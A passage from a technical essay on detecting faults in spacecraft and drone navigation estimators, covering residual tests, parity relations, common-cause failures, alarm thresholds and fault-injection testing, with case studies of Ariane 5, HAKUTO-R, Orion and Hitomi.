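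This test depends on P matching the estimate's actual uncertainty. If the estimator in the first example incorrectly reported a standard deviation of 2 metres, W would shrink to 229 and the good reading of 1,040 metres would fail with a d² of 7.0. If it reported 100 metres, the bad reading would pass with a d² of 0.98. Setting P too low is the more dangerous mistake when the belief is wrong, because the software then rejects the readings that could correct it.

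A large residual shows that the reading and the belief disagree, but not which is wrong. Discarding the reading is correct only if the belief is right. HAKUTO-R's software rejected correct altitude data over a cliff because the data disagreed with its estimate. Carpenter and D'Souza recommend that controllers be able to choose one of three settings for each type of measurement: accept a reading if it passes the test, always reject it, or always use it. After five seconds of disagreement, Schiaparelli's software in effect switched itself to always using the reading.

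Screening out large residuals also helps because H describes h accurately only near the current estimate, so the correction from a very large residual can be badly wrong even when the reading is right. For this reason, Carpenter and D'Souza consider screening essential in filters that use this approximation, even when the sensor noise is exactly as assumed.

### Parity relations

The residual above depends on the agent's existing belief. A parity relation removes that dependence by combining the readings so that the unknown state cancels out. For readings that depend linearly on the state, write

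y = Hx + n + f

where x is now the true state, n is the noise and f is the error that a fault adds to the readings. Then choose a matrix V, not all zeros, such that VH = 0. Multiplying the readings by V gives

Vy = VHx + Vn + Vf = V(n + f)

The state has disappeared, so Vy depends only on noise and faults. Without a fault, Vy should stay close to zero wherever the vehicle is.

Suppose a drone has three sources of height. Satellite navigation gives its height above sea level, z. A stored map gives the height of the ground below it, t. A radar measures its height above the ground, z − t. The unknowns are z and t, so the rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), and V = (1, −1, −1) satisfies VH = 0. This means that satellite height minus map height minus radar height should be zero.

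Suppose the drone flies at 520 metres over ground that is 400 metres high. Satellite navigation gives the drone's altitude as 522 metres, the map gives the ground's as 401, and the radar measures 119 metres between them. The parity check gives 522 − 401 − 119 = 2 metres. If the standard deviations are 2, 2 and 1 metres respectively, the variance of the result is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. The statistic is 2²/9, or 0.44, and the readings pass. If the radar reads 150 instead, the check gives −29, the statistic rises to 93, and the readings fail. Neither case requires a prior estimate of the drone's height.

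Chow and colleagues describe using such a relation to make a synthetic measurement. Subtracting the map height from the satellite height gives a second estimate of the height the radar measures. The drone has only one such relation because it has three readings and two unknowns. With only two readings, any pair of values would fit some height and some terrain, so the drone could not check the readings against each other.

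Engineers developed these relations for aircraft navigation and control. In *Parity Functions as Universal Residual Generators and Tool for Fault Detectability Analysis*, Nyberg (1997) traces the terms to Potter and Suman, who defined them in 1977 for readings taken at the same instant. In *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (1984), Chow and Willsky extended the method to readings taken at different times. Frank later added ways to ignore disturbances and faults that a particular check is not meant to detect, and Höfling adapted the method to continuous-time models. In *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems*, Gustafsson formally related parity relations to the residuals of a Kalman filter, the standard estimator for navigation.

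A residual that compares readings from different times may reveal a constant sensor error only briefly. Suppose a car travels at a steady 20 m/s and its speed sensor starts to read 5 m/s too high. With one reading a second, the residual v(k) − v(k−1) − T · a(k−1) is 5 when the fault begins and zero again a second later, because both speed readings then contain the same error and it cancels out. Software that misses that single nonzero value can't detect the fault from later values of this residual.

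Chow describes two alternatives. The first is to predict the speed from one early reading and the accelerometer alone. This keeps the residual at 5, but the accelerometer's errors add up over time. The second is to correct the prediction by a fraction of each residual. With a fraction of 0.2, the residual shrinks from 5 to 4 to 3.2 and falls below 1 after eight seconds, because the estimate moves towards the faulty reading. A Kalman filter corrects its estimate in a similar way, so a fault it doesn't reject at first can become part of its belief.

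Errors in the model also affect parity relations. If H is uncertain, there may be no single V that cancels the state for every plausible H. Chow and colleagues therefore list a set of plausible models and look for the combinations of readings that stay closest to zero across all of them. A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds these combinations and ranks them from least to most sensitive to model errors. A lower-ranked combination may still be worth keeping if it reacts strongly to a particular fault.

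### Errors that fit the model

Now suppose that both the satellite height and the radar reading are 30 metres too high. The parity check gives 552 − 401 − 149 = 2 metres, the same as before. The check passes even though the drone believes it has 30 metres more clearance than it does.

The general rule takes one line of algebra. If the fault has the form f = Hc, where c is any change in the state, then

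Vf = VHc = 0

The readings are y = H(x + c) + n, the same readings that healthy sensors would produce if the true state were x + c. No formula that uses only these readings can distinguish the two cases. Nyberg proves a condition for when a fault is detectable in a linear system that changes over time, and concludes that detectability depends on the system, not on the particular check. A better check therefore cannot reveal such an error unless the sensors or the model change. Someone who knows the model and can alter several readings can deliberately choose errors of this form.

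Another measurement does help. If the drone also carries a barometer that measures z, the matrix H gains a row, which gives the drone a second parity relation, satellite height minus barometer height. The 30-metre error now shows up unless the barometer is wrong by the same amount.

Comparing the readings with a prediction based on the recent past also gives some protection, mainly against sudden errors, since a drone can't rise 30 metres in an instant. But if the error in the height readings grows by 10 centimetres a second, each new reading can be close enough to the prediction to pass, and the filter's estimate rises with the readings until it is 30 metres too high after five minutes.

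### Common causes and the first flight of Ariane 5

Two matching errors are unlikely if they arise independently. If each of two units fails on one flight in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in a million. Now suppose a tenth of each unit's failures come from a cause that affects both. Both then fail on about one flight in 10,000, a hundred times as often, even though each unit is as reliable as before.

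Ariane 5, a European rocket, was destroyed this way on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket had two inertial reference units, with identical hardware and software, to measure its orientation and movement. The main computer was to switch to the back-up if the active unit failed.

About 30 seconds after lift-off, both units tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, but the number was above 32,767, the largest value that format can hold. The back-up unit shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up.

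The software came from Ariane 4, on which the number could not grow so large early in the flight. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster. Engineers had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they believed that physics limited the values or that the margin was large. The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off.

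The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board attributed the shutdown rule to a habit of considering only random hardware failures. If a component in one unit breaks at random, it makes sense to stop that unit and use the other. But a design error is in both units from the start, and here it shut down both while they were still healthy. After the inquiry, ESA announced in *Ariane 501* (1996) that it would change the fault handling so that the units no longer shut down their processors, and would review how the rocket managed double failures.

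Comparing the two units would not have revealed the problem, because they agreed until they stopped. A useful second estimate would have had to come from another source. For example, the main computer could have used the nozzle commands it had just given to predict the rocket's orientation for a short time. A sudden, large deviation from that prediction would have been good evidence that the diagnostic data did not show the rocket's real orientation.

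Other safety-critical systems are vulnerable to failures like Ariane 5's. Hitt and Mulcare (2001), in *Fault-Tolerant Avionics*, a handbook chapter on aircraft electronics, consider simultaneous failures the main threat to such systems, ahead of physical breakdowns. They list design errors, lightning, heat, vibration and salt water as causes. One remedy is to use computers that calculate the same output in different ways.

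An estimate made by a different method is often less precise. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* records that back-up systems on earlier spacecraft were usually unlike the main system and generally performed less well. But a crude estimate can still catch large errors. Suppose a lander checks its altitude against an independent estimate with a standard deviation of 200 metres. The check will miss an error of 100 metres, but with a 60-degree tilt error, Schiaparelli's altitude would have been wrong by 2 km, or ten standard deviations.

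### Testing whether two estimates are independent

An engineer can find out how independent two estimates are by tracing each one back to its raw inputs and listing everything it depends on. Comparing the estimates may miss errors in anything that appears on both lists.

| What both estimates use | An error that could pass unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Two radar ranges become altitudes with the help of one faulty tilt estimate |
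| Assumptions | Two programs both rely on a limit that held only for an older rocket |
| Code | Two units run the same faulty number conversion |
| Training data | Two image classifiers learned from photographs with the same wrong labels |

The list should include assumptions that nobody wrote into the program. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the code about the values it receives, and check each one against the limits of the equipment. A second team that writes different software may still share the first team's assumptions. For example, the specification for Ariane 5's inertial units left out the new rocket's trajectory, so a second team working from it could have misjudged the same number.

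The list is harder to make for trained models, because a developer may not know everything in the training data. Using models from different companies reduces the overlap but doesn't eliminate it, as the experiment by Tan and colleagues showed. When a model rereads its own answer, the second reading and the answer share every item in the table.

Shared errors also distort the statistics. If two estimates have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is

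σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

Suppose two altitude estimates are each typically wrong by 50 metres. If their errors are independent, the estimates will typically differ by about 71 metres. If their errors have a correlation of 0.98, the estimates will typically differ by only about 10 metres, although each is as inaccurate as before. Very close agreement can therefore be a reason to look for a shared source.

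### A current flight design

*Flight-Ready Precise and Robust Carrier-Phase GNSS Navigation Software for Distributed Space Systems* (Low, Bell and D'Amico, 2025) describes software that combines most of these methods. It was designed for missions such as VISORS, a telescope made of two small satellites meant to photograph the Sun while flying 40 metres apart. The satellites work out their relative position from GPS signals, and it must be accurate to within a centimetre.

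The screening has three layers. The software begins with reasonableness checks and rejects, for example, impossible ranges, outdated timestamps and orbits whose eccentricity is negative. It then compares the residual with its expected variation and discards a measurement if

‖r‖² > κ · tr(W)

where ‖r‖² is the sum of the squared residuals and tr(W) is the sum of their expected variances. (The formula in the paper has the labels for accepting and discarding swapped.) The factor κ is adjustable, and Low and colleagues give 5 as an example. For a single measurement, this is the r²/W test with a limit of 5, which would discard about one healthy reading in 40 if the noise followed a bell curve. For several at once it is cruder than the chi-squared test, since it ignores how their errors are related.

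The last layer checks for persistent faults. It keeps a running mean and variance of the residuals, along with a count of outliers that decays over time. If that count exceeds the limit given by a statistical inequality, the software declares its navigation unreliable. The inequality holds for any distribution with a single peak, so this layer does not require the residuals to be normally distributed.

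Low and colleagues tested the design in a simulated flight of about two and a half days. GPS receivers can measure distance by counting the waves of the radio signal, and they sometimes miscount. After 24 hours, the researchers introduced miscounts of around 1,500 waves, or nearly 300 metres, on 6 of one satellite's 12 active channels. The second layer rejected most of the bad measurements. Some got through, but their large residuals increased the number of outliers until the last layer raised the alarm. The software then reset its estimates of the wave counts, and the residuals returned to normal after one orbit.

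The test involved a single large fault that left half the channels healthy, so it does not show how the software would handle subtler errors. Some of those would fit the model, such as an error that shifts every channel by the same distance. A GPS receiver has to estimate its own clock error along with its position, and a clock error changes all the measured distances equally, so the filter could attribute the whole shift to the clock.

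In another test, the researchers moved the antenna 5 centimetres from where the filter assumed it was. The filter absorbed most of the error into its estimates of the clock and the wave counts, so the relative position was wrong by only a few millimetres. For the final alignment, VISORS also uses a laser on one satellite to measure the distance to a reflector on the other. This measurement does not depend on the GPS satellites or the receivers.

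## Setting alarm thresholds and testing the checks

A check misses errors if its limit is too loose and rejects correct readings if it is too tight. The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander, HAKUTO-R Mission 1, after the lander's software rejected correct altitude readings.

### How HAKUTO-R rejected a working sensor

The lander began its descent from about 100 km at 00:40 Japanese time on 26 April 2023. It calculated its altitude with an inertial unit and measured it with a laser rangefinder. SpaceNews reported from the company's briefing that the two values had converged. Then the lander crossed the rim of Atlas crater, where it was due to land, and the ground beneath it dropped by about 3 km. The rangefinder correctly measured the increase in altitude. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the gap between the measured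 and estimated altitudes was larger than expected, so the software attributed it to a faulty sensor and blocked the rangefinder's readings from then on.

The lander carried out the rest of the landing as planned, but 5 km too high. It slowed to less than 1 m/s, upright, and estimated its altitude as zero. It kept sinking slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then it fell. A 5 km fall in lunar gravity takes about 80 seconds and ends at about 127 m/s, which is consistent with the speed of more than 100 m/s that SpaceNews reported. The crater rim accounts for 3 km of the error. The other 2 km may have built up afterwards, since an inertial estimate drifts when nothing corrects it.

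Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said the filter was there to make the control system more robust if a sensor failed. That was a reasonable worry, because the company's second lander crashed in June 2025 after a real rangefinder fault. ispace (2025) found that valid measurements arrived too late for the lander to slow down. Removing the filter would therefore have left the first lander less protected against sensor failure.

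Some invented figures show how a sensible-looking limit can reject a correct reading. Suppose the estimated altitude and the rangefinder each have a standard deviation of 100 metres. The variance of the residual is then

W = 100² + 100² = 20,000

and a residual of 3,000 metres scores

d² = 3,000² / 20,000 = 450

A chi-squared limit of 9 corresponds to a gap of three standard deviations. The gap for this reading is 21 standard deviations, so it fails the test. If the assumptions were right, a healthy system would almost never produce a gap that large, and a broken sensor would be the best explanation.

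But the estimate of height above the ground also depends on the height of the ground. If the engineers allow for 2 km of uncertainty in the terrain, the variance becomes

W = 2,000² + 100² + 100² = 4,020,000

and the same residual scores only 2.2. The reading passes, and a Kalman filter would then move the estimate by 2,993 of the 3,000 metres.

The wider limit accepts any residual up to about 6 km, so a rangefinder that is wrong by 5 km will also pass. A terrain map mostly avoids this problem, because the software can subtract the expected drop before it calculates the residual. If the map is accurate to 50 metres, W is 22,500, and a 3 km sensor fault still scores 400. The limit then needs to be wide only near the rim, where a small error in the lander's estimated horizontal position can make the software place it on the wrong side of the cliff.

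### How an overconfident estimator locks out the truth

A Kalman filter can recover from wrongly rejecting a reading. Between readings, it increases its stated uncertainty by an amount the engineers choose, called process noise. If it keeps rejecting a sensor's readings, its uncertainty grows until they pass the check again.

But the recovery can take too long. In the invented example, a 3 km residual passes only when W reaches 1,000,000, so the variance of the estimate has to grow from 10,000 to 990,000. This takes 98 seconds if the variance grows by 10,000 square metres per second, but more than two and a half hours if it grows by 100. HAKUTO-R's whole descent was due to last about an hour. Waiting will not help at all if the software shuts a sensor out permanently, as ispace's description suggests.

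During this time, the filter's stated uncertainty stays small because the filter is configured to assume small errors and has discarded the only readings that suggest otherwise. An operator who looks only at this uncertainty will think the estimate is sound. The count of rejected readings is a better warning.

A very precise sensor can also make a filter overconfident if its reading arrives while the estimate is still very uncertain, as Carpenter and D'Souza describe. Suppose an altitude estimate has a standard deviation of 2,000 metres and the sensor has one of 10 metres. After one reading, the filter lowers its standard deviation to about 10 metres. That is correct if the reading depends linearly on the state. If it doesn't, as with a radar whose tilt is uncertain, the filter's linear approximation can leave a real error of, say, 100 metres. The next good reading then has a residual of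 100 metres against a W of only 200, so it scores 50 and the filter rejects it.

### Letting good readings back in

NASA engineers developed a remedy for this second problem for the Space Shuttle. Underweighting makes the filter trust a precise reading less while its own estimate is very uncertain. It adds a term to the variance of the residual:

W = (1 + β) H P Hᵀ + R

On the Shuttle, β was 0.2 when the uncertainty in position exceeded 1,000 metres, and zero otherwise. In the example above, the estimate now moves five sixths of the way to the reading, and its standard deviation falls to about 820 metres instead of 10. A next residual of 400 metres would now be less than half a standard deviation, so the reading would pass and the filter could continue to correct itself.

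A simpler approach is to treat the sensor as noisier than it is. Carpenter and D'Souza advise against this because the approximation error depends on how uncertain the estimate was, not on the sensor's noise.

Underweighting would not have saved HAKUTO-R if its estimate was as overconfident as the one in the invented example, because the extra term applies only when the filter's stated uncertainty is large. Carpenter and D'Souza's advice on recovery fits that case better. They suggest resetting the covariance and keeping the estimate when a filter has begun to reject readings because its covariance is too small, but the estimate still seems sound. Resetting the standard deviation to 2 km would let the filter accept the next reading despite the 3 km residual. This is less drastic than restarting the whole filter, which would also discard a good estimate of speed.

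A reset is dangerous if the sensor really has failed, because the filter will then accept the bad reading and move almost all the way to it. Always using the sensor, which the NASA handbook labels "force", is also dangerous in that case. Carpenter and D'Souza also recommend keeping a backup estimate of the trajectory. New measurements can't corrupt the backup until engineers refresh it, so they can compare it with the filter before deciding what to do. During a landing, they may have little time to decide. HAKUTO-R stayed in contact until it crashed, but a command to force the rangefinder's readings would have been useful only while there was enough fuel left to fly the last 5 km.

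NASA's Orion capsule used both screening and underweighting on Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon in November and December 2022. Sullivan and D'Souza, in *Extended Kalman Filter Performance on the Artemis-1 Mission*, identify three moments when underweighting might be particularly necessary: when the launch abort system stops covering the antennas, when Orion returns from the Moon, and when the radio blackout of re-entry ends. In each case, Orion suddenly receives accurate satellite navigation readings after a period without them, during which its estimate has become uncertain.

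Orion's filters rejected no measurements in 25 days. They accepted more than two million star tracker readings on each of two navigation channels and more than four million on a third. With a limit of three standard deviations and normally distributed noise, two million healthy readings would produce about 5,400 rejections, so the limit was probably wider, or the real noise was smaller than the engineers had assumed. Other software also removed stale and invalid data before it reached the filters.

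The flight is good evidence that Orion's settings do not cause the filters to reject readings from healthy sensors. The clearest example came early in the flight, when the star trackers stopped supplying readings for nearly an hour, partly because debris from the separation of the upper stage interfered with them. The error in the estimated orientation grew until the residuals were almost 0.3 degrees, about 30 times their usual size. When the readings resumed, the filters accepted them and the residuals quickly shrank. If the filters' estimate of their own uncertainty had stayed at its usual level during the gap, they would probably have rejected every reading. But the flight provides no evidence that the filters would reject a bad reading, since none reached them.

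### False alarms and delay

A limit of three standard deviations can cause frequent false alarms when readings are checked often. If healthy readings follow a bell curve, 0.27% of them will exceed the limit, so a computer that checks ten readings a second will raise a false alarm every 37 seconds on average.

Persistence is the usual cure. The abort triggers on NASA's Space Launch System rocket work this way, as Melcher, Cruz and colleagues, in *Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology*, describe. A flight computer recommends an abort only if a value stays beyond its threshold for a set period. If a check requires five failures in a row, and the errors are independent, the chance that any given five readings all fail is

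0.0027⁵ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹³

At ten checks a second, that is one false alarm in about 22,000 years, but alarms for real faults also come later. The delay depends heavily on the size of the fault. The table gives the average wait for an alarm when a fault adds a constant error to every reading, assuming ten checks a second and independent noise.

| Error added by the fault | Alarm on one failed check | Alarm on five failures in a row |
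|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 37 seconds | 22,000 years |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.6 seconds | 20 minutes |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.2 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.1 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 6 standard deviations | 0.1 seconds | 0.5 seconds |

Requiring a check to fail repeatedly before it raises an alarm delays the alarm by less than half a second for large faults. But when the error is two standard deviations, an alarm that would have been prompt may come after the landing. Averaging the readings over a longer period is a better way to detect small, steady errors than counting failures.

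These figures assume that each reading has an independent error. Suppose the error stays the same for a second at a time, so that ten consecutive readings share it. If one of them fails, they all fail, so five failures in a row are as likely as one. A false alarm then comes about every six minutes with or without the persistence rule. The touchdown software on Mars Polar Lander had this weakness, because one jolt could produce both of the positive readings it required.

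Such errors are common. Carpenter and D'Souza warn that many modern sensors process their own data before sending them, often with a Kalman filter, which spreads one error over many outputs. The persistence period therefore has to be several times longer than a typical error lasts. A manufacturer's data sheet can give the correct size of the errors but omit how long they last, so an engineer can find that out only by recording the sensor's output and measuring how quickly its errors change.

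The size of the errors can be just as uncertain. Shuttle engineers set their limits at three standard deviations for a single value and √2 times that for the difference between two sensors. According to NASA's history of the Shuttle's electronics, in most cases they had to derive the standard deviation by analysis, because there was too little test data or because the tests had not been designed to produce it. If the real standard deviation is one and a half times the assumed one, a limit meant to be three standard deviations is actually two. Healthy readings then fail 4.6% of the time, and false alarms occur every 2.2 seconds instead of every 37.

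A persistence requirement also doesn't help when a sensor has failed permanently. In the example by Melcher and colleagues, a rocket averages four pressure sensors to detect a dangerous loss of pressure. Suppose the normal pressure is 100 units, the sensors can read up to 200, and the alarm sounds below 60. If two sensors fail to zero, the average drops to 50 and stays there, so the computer recommends aborting a healthy flight. If the pressure falls to 40 while one sensor is stuck at 200, the average is 80 and no alarm sounds. Designers can address this by removing bad sensors before averaging, or by using a middle value instead of the average.

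### What an alarm costs

Someone still has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable. Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues point out in *Fault Management Metrics* that a false alarm makes the system respond to a failure that does not exist, which can lead to the loss of data, spare equipment or the whole mission. Each new check therefore adds ways for the system to fail.

A simple formula makes the trade explicit:

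expected cost = p · m · C₁ + (1 − p) · f · C₂

Here p is the probability of a fault, m is the share of faults the check misses, and f is the probability of a false alarm when there is no fault. C₁ is the cost of a missed fault and C₂ the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a fault occurs on one mission in 1,000, and missing it costs $100 million. A loose limit misses 10% of faults and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of healthy missions, while a tight limit misses 1% of faults but raises a false alarm on 2% of healthy missions.

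If the response to an alarm is to abandon a task worth $1 million, the loose limit costs about $11,000 per mission and the tight one about $21,000. The loose limit is better even though it misses ten times as many faults. If the response is a pause that costs $100,000, the loose limit costs about $10,100 per mission and the tight one about $3,000. The right threshold therefore depends on the response to the alarm, and a system with a cheap, safe response can use a more sensitive check.

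Because faults are rare, most alarms may be false even when the check is good. With the tight limit, 1,000 missions produce about one real alarm and 20 false ones. Operators will be tempted to ignore an alarm that is usually false or switch it off, which is another reason to choose a response that takes little time or effort.

### Testing with injected faults

These calculations rely on assumed error rates, so engineers also have to test the checks by deliberately introducing faults. The fault classes used by Melcher and colleagues are a useful starting list. A failed sensor may drop to zero, jump to the end of its scale, or settle on some value in between. Large, sudden failures are fairly easy to detect, but slow drifts are hard to detect without many false alarms. A test that only unplugs sensors will therefore overstate how well the checks work.

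Faults near the alarm threshold are often the most informative to test. If an alarm requires an error of 300 metres lasting half a second, the test should include errors of 250 and 350 metres, and errors that last 0.4 and 0.6 seconds. It should also include a drift so slow that no single step looks suspicious.

A fault that is obvious in one phase of operation can be undetectable in another. In orbit, the Shuttle turned so slowly that its gyroscopes normally read close to zero, so a gyroscope that had failed at zero looked the same as a healthy one. NASA's engineers found that they could not detect this fault even with four gyroscopes. If two had failed this way unnoticed, the software could later have switched off two working ones. The first fix prevented that, but it made the software switch between signals so often that the thrusters used significantly more fuel. Engineers should therefore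 inject each fault in every phase, and repeat all the tests after they repair a check.

Tests also need inputs that are surprising but correct. HAKUTO-R needed two tests, one in which the ground is flat and a faulty rangefinder adds 3 km to its reading, and one in which the rangefinder works and the ground drops by 3 km. The first reading after the jump is the same in both cases, so the software can pass both tests only if it uses more information, such as a terrain map.

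Nobody can list every fault in advance. Johnson and colleagues suggest testing detectors meant to catch unknown failures with the full range of mathematically possible values, including values with no known physical cause. Researchers test language-model agents in a similar way, by changing what a software tool returns.

### Random simulation and worst cases

Engineers usually test a landing with Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats it thousands of times with randomly chosen winds, sensor errors and other conditions. This shows how often the checks fail under ordinary variation, but it is a poor way to find failures caused by rare combinations of conditions. Suppose a landing fails only when three independent conditions are each in their worst 5%. This happens in one run in 8,000 on average, so 1,000 runs have only a 12% chance of including it. An engineer who sets all three conditions to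 their worst values can find the problem in a single run.

Worst-case analysis can also miss failures, because the most extreme input is not always the most dangerous. A 60-degree error in Schiaparelli's tilt would have been harder to catch than the actual 165-degree error, so testing has to cover intermediate values too. Neither method can reveal what the model leaves out, such as the violent parachute opening that Schiaparelli's simulations missed.

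Detailed simulation also takes a lot of work. For the Space Launch System's abort triggers, Melcher and colleagues instead calculated upper bounds on the error rates. When they could not tell how a component would fail, they counted the failure both as a drop to zero and as a jump to full scale, which raised the estimates of both false alarms and missed faults. They also included single causes that disable several sensors together. These bounds are pessimistic, so if they are low enough, nobody needs to build the more detailed model.

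### Measuring how good the checks are

After the tests, the engineers need a few measures of whether the checks are worth having. Johnson and colleagues start with coverage, the share of dangerous failures that a check could in theory detect, weighted by how likely each failure is. They then ask how often the check detects a failure it covers, and how often the response works after a detection.

Their worked example is an imaginary planetary probe. The risk of a propellant leak on the way to the planet is 3 in 10,000. The probe's two relevant checks look for unwanted rotation and lopsided thruster firing, and together they cover 90% of leaks. They detect 99% of those, and the response succeeds in 98% of the detected cases:

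0.90 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.87

The probe survives 87% of leaks. Most of the remaining risk comes from the 10% of leaks that cause little or no rotation, which neither check can detect at any threshold. A pressure sensor in the tank could therefore improve survival much more than adjusting the limits, which would help very little.

The same example shows why engineers should measure delay separately. If the probe's computer fails as it enters orbit around the planet, a timer detects most of the failures and restarts the computer. But the restart takes longer than the probe can go without control, so the response succeeds in 0% of cases and detecting the failure doesn't help. According to Johnson and colleagues, the time before a failure does its damage ranges from milliseconds for electrical failures to weeks for some thermal ones. Since a response that is usually fast enough can still sometimes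 be too slow, engineers should record the slowest response times as well as the average.

Low false alarm rates take many tests to measure. If a check raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy missions, there is a 5% chance that 300 healthy test runs will pass without one. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 healthy runs without an alarm.

Grouping failures can keep this work manageable in large systems. When Johnson and colleagues wrote, the Space Launch System had over 16,000 known ways for a part to fail. Many produce the same symptoms, so the analysts grouped them into about 1,300 scenarios that could end the mission, and then into just over 100 cases to calculate.

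### Retesting when conditions change

A test result holds only for the conditions tested. ispace originally planned to land HAKUTO-R in Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters, and tested that landing extensively. After the critical design review in February 2021, the company moved the site to Atlas crater to offer more to its customers. Accounts of the briefing differ on when it chose the final site. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, says it was just a month before the December 2022 launch, while Quartz says it was months before.

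The limit was reasonable for the plain, where a sudden 3 km change in altitude could only have been a sensor fault. It was wrong for the new site, but the code stayed the same. ispace concluded that its simulations had not adequately included the terrain along the new route. According to Mehta, the simulations used real terrain data, so a simulated flight over the rim of Atlas would have included the drop. The American company Draper had written the landing software, but ispace accepted the blame because the problem came from the requirements ispace had set.

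Writing the reason beside each threshold would make such problems easier to spot. If the entry for the altitude filter had read "assumes that the height of the ground never changes by more than 500 metres between readings" (an invented figure), anyone planning a new route could have checked it against a map. The entry should also record the sensor, its noise and the vehicle's speed, since a change in any of them can make the threshold wrong.

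SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) reports that ispace officials stressed that the software fixes made after the first crash worked on the second mission, but this time the hardware did not perform as planned. ispace thinks the rangefinder probably deteriorated during the flight or had never performed as well as expected. The company is choosing its landing sensors again and testing them more widely, at a cost of up to 1.5 billion yen over its next two missions.

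## Working out which belief is wrong

Identifying the faulty source takes more evidence than detecting that something is wrong, because a disagreement between two sources does not show which of them is wrong. Software with no other evidence can only follow a rule that its designers chose in advance. HAKUTO-R's designers chose to distrust the rangefinder, and Schiaparelli's designers never questioned the estimated orientation.

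### Patterns among three altitude sources

Suppose a drone has three estimates of its altitude above sea level. Source A adds a radar range to the height of the ground on a stored map. Source B is satellite navigation. Source C photographs the ground and calculates the altitude by matching the pictures to the map. A gives 1,010 metres, B gives 1,400 and C gives 990. The differences are

A − B = −390

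B − C = 410

A − C = 20

and the engineers have set a limit of 100 metres for each. The table shows which differences each fault would push over the limit.

| What is wrong | A − B | B − C | A − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large | Small | Large |
| B | Large | Large | Small |
| C | Small | Large | Large |
| The map used by A and C | Large | Large | Small |

The drone's readings match the pattern for a fault in B, but they also match the pattern for an error in the map. If the map shows the ground 400 metres too low, A and C will both be wrong by about that much and will still agree. A majority vote would then discard B, the only correct estimate. So the table needs a separate row for a common cause, and the drone needs another source to distinguish a map error from a fault in B. A barometer reading of 1,390 metres would support B and suggest that the map is wrong.

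Small faults give less clear patterns. If B reads 1,100, only 100 metres too high, A − B is −90, which passes, and B − C is 110, which fails. A single failure matches no row, so it is better to compare the sizes of the differences with what each fault would produce than to look for an exact match of passes and failures.

### How Hitomi rejected its star tracker

Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray satellite, broke up on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), by Japan's space agency, JAXA, traces the loss to a false estimate of the satellite's rotation.

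Hitomi carried gyroscopes and star trackers, which are cameras that determine orientation from the positions of stars. It was using one of its two trackers that day. Gyroscopes have a small, steady error called a bias. A Kalman filter used the star tracker's readings to estimate this bias, and the software corrected the gyroscope readings for it.

Early that morning, Hitomi turned towards a new target, and the Earth blocked the tracker's view until 04:00 Japanese time. The tracker locked onto its stars at about 04:10, and the filter restarted. In a later, fuller report, JAXA (2016) explained that the designers had tuned the filter to react strongly after a restart so that observations could resume quickly. The bias estimate therefore always jumped at first, and further star readings brought it back down. This time the tracker lost its lock within minutes, and the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees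 per hour, while the real bias was about 0.3. JAXA had no telemetry from those minutes and reconstructed what happened from later data and simulations.

The software now calculated that Hitomi was turning, although it was motionless. To stop this imaginary rotation, the software used the reaction wheels, which turn a satellite by changing their own spin. This made Hitomi turn at about 21.7 degrees per hour, while its estimated orientation did not change.

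Hitomi's star tracker was working again by 04:14 and measured the true orientation. But the software ignored any star reading that differed from its own estimate by more than 1 degree, and at 21.7 degrees per hour an error of that size builds up in less than three minutes. The designers chose this rule because star readings sometimes contained noise, the gyroscopes were fairly accurate on their own, and controllers could intervene from the ground. The rule makes sense for a single stray reading, but the software applied it for almost six hours to readings that showed a steady turn.

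Hitomi also had Sun sensors, which could have contradicted the estimate. But the safety software calculated the angle to the Sun from the estimated orientation, so its check of that angle could not reveal an error in the estimate. The designers had left the Sun sensors out of the check to avoid false alarms that would interrupt observations. The sensors were accurate only within 20 degrees, while normal observations allowed the Sun to be up to 30 degrees off. The designers also decided against an alarm for when the Sun was more than 41 degrees off. At its rate of turn, Hitomi would have reached that limit within about three and a quarter hours, even from the least favourable angle allowed.

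The telemetry also contained evidence of the orientation error. When Hitomi passed over a ground station at 05:49, it was producing less power than normal and some parts were unusually hot or cold, but nobody addressed the error. The telemetry included a count of how long the software had gone without using a star reading. The project had decided to have people monitor this count rather than set an automatic alarm on it, but it had not communicated the procedure properly.

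Meanwhile, the wheels kept gaining momentum. Electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field should have removed it, but the software controlled them using the wrong orientation. By the last contact, the momentum had reached 112 newton-metre-seconds, close to the limit of 120. Once the momentum passed the limit, the software diagnosed a fault in the wheels and switched to a safe mode that used thrusters.

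This mode relied on the Sun sensors and backup equipment, so it could have recovered from the false estimate. But four weeks earlier, controllers had uploaded incorrect thruster settings. An operator had failed to convert some negative numbers to positive ones, and nobody had tested the new settings in the simulator. The thrusters made Hitomi spin faster until its solar panels and an extended boom broke off.

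JAXA found that an alarm from a suitable Sun sensor would have started a gentler safe mode, which used the wheels and reset the bias estimate. The momentum alarm triggered the thrusters instead. JAXA recommended that satellites not reject star readings for long periods, and that they check their orientation against Sun sensors or solar power when star readings are unavailable.

### Conflict sets and hitting sets

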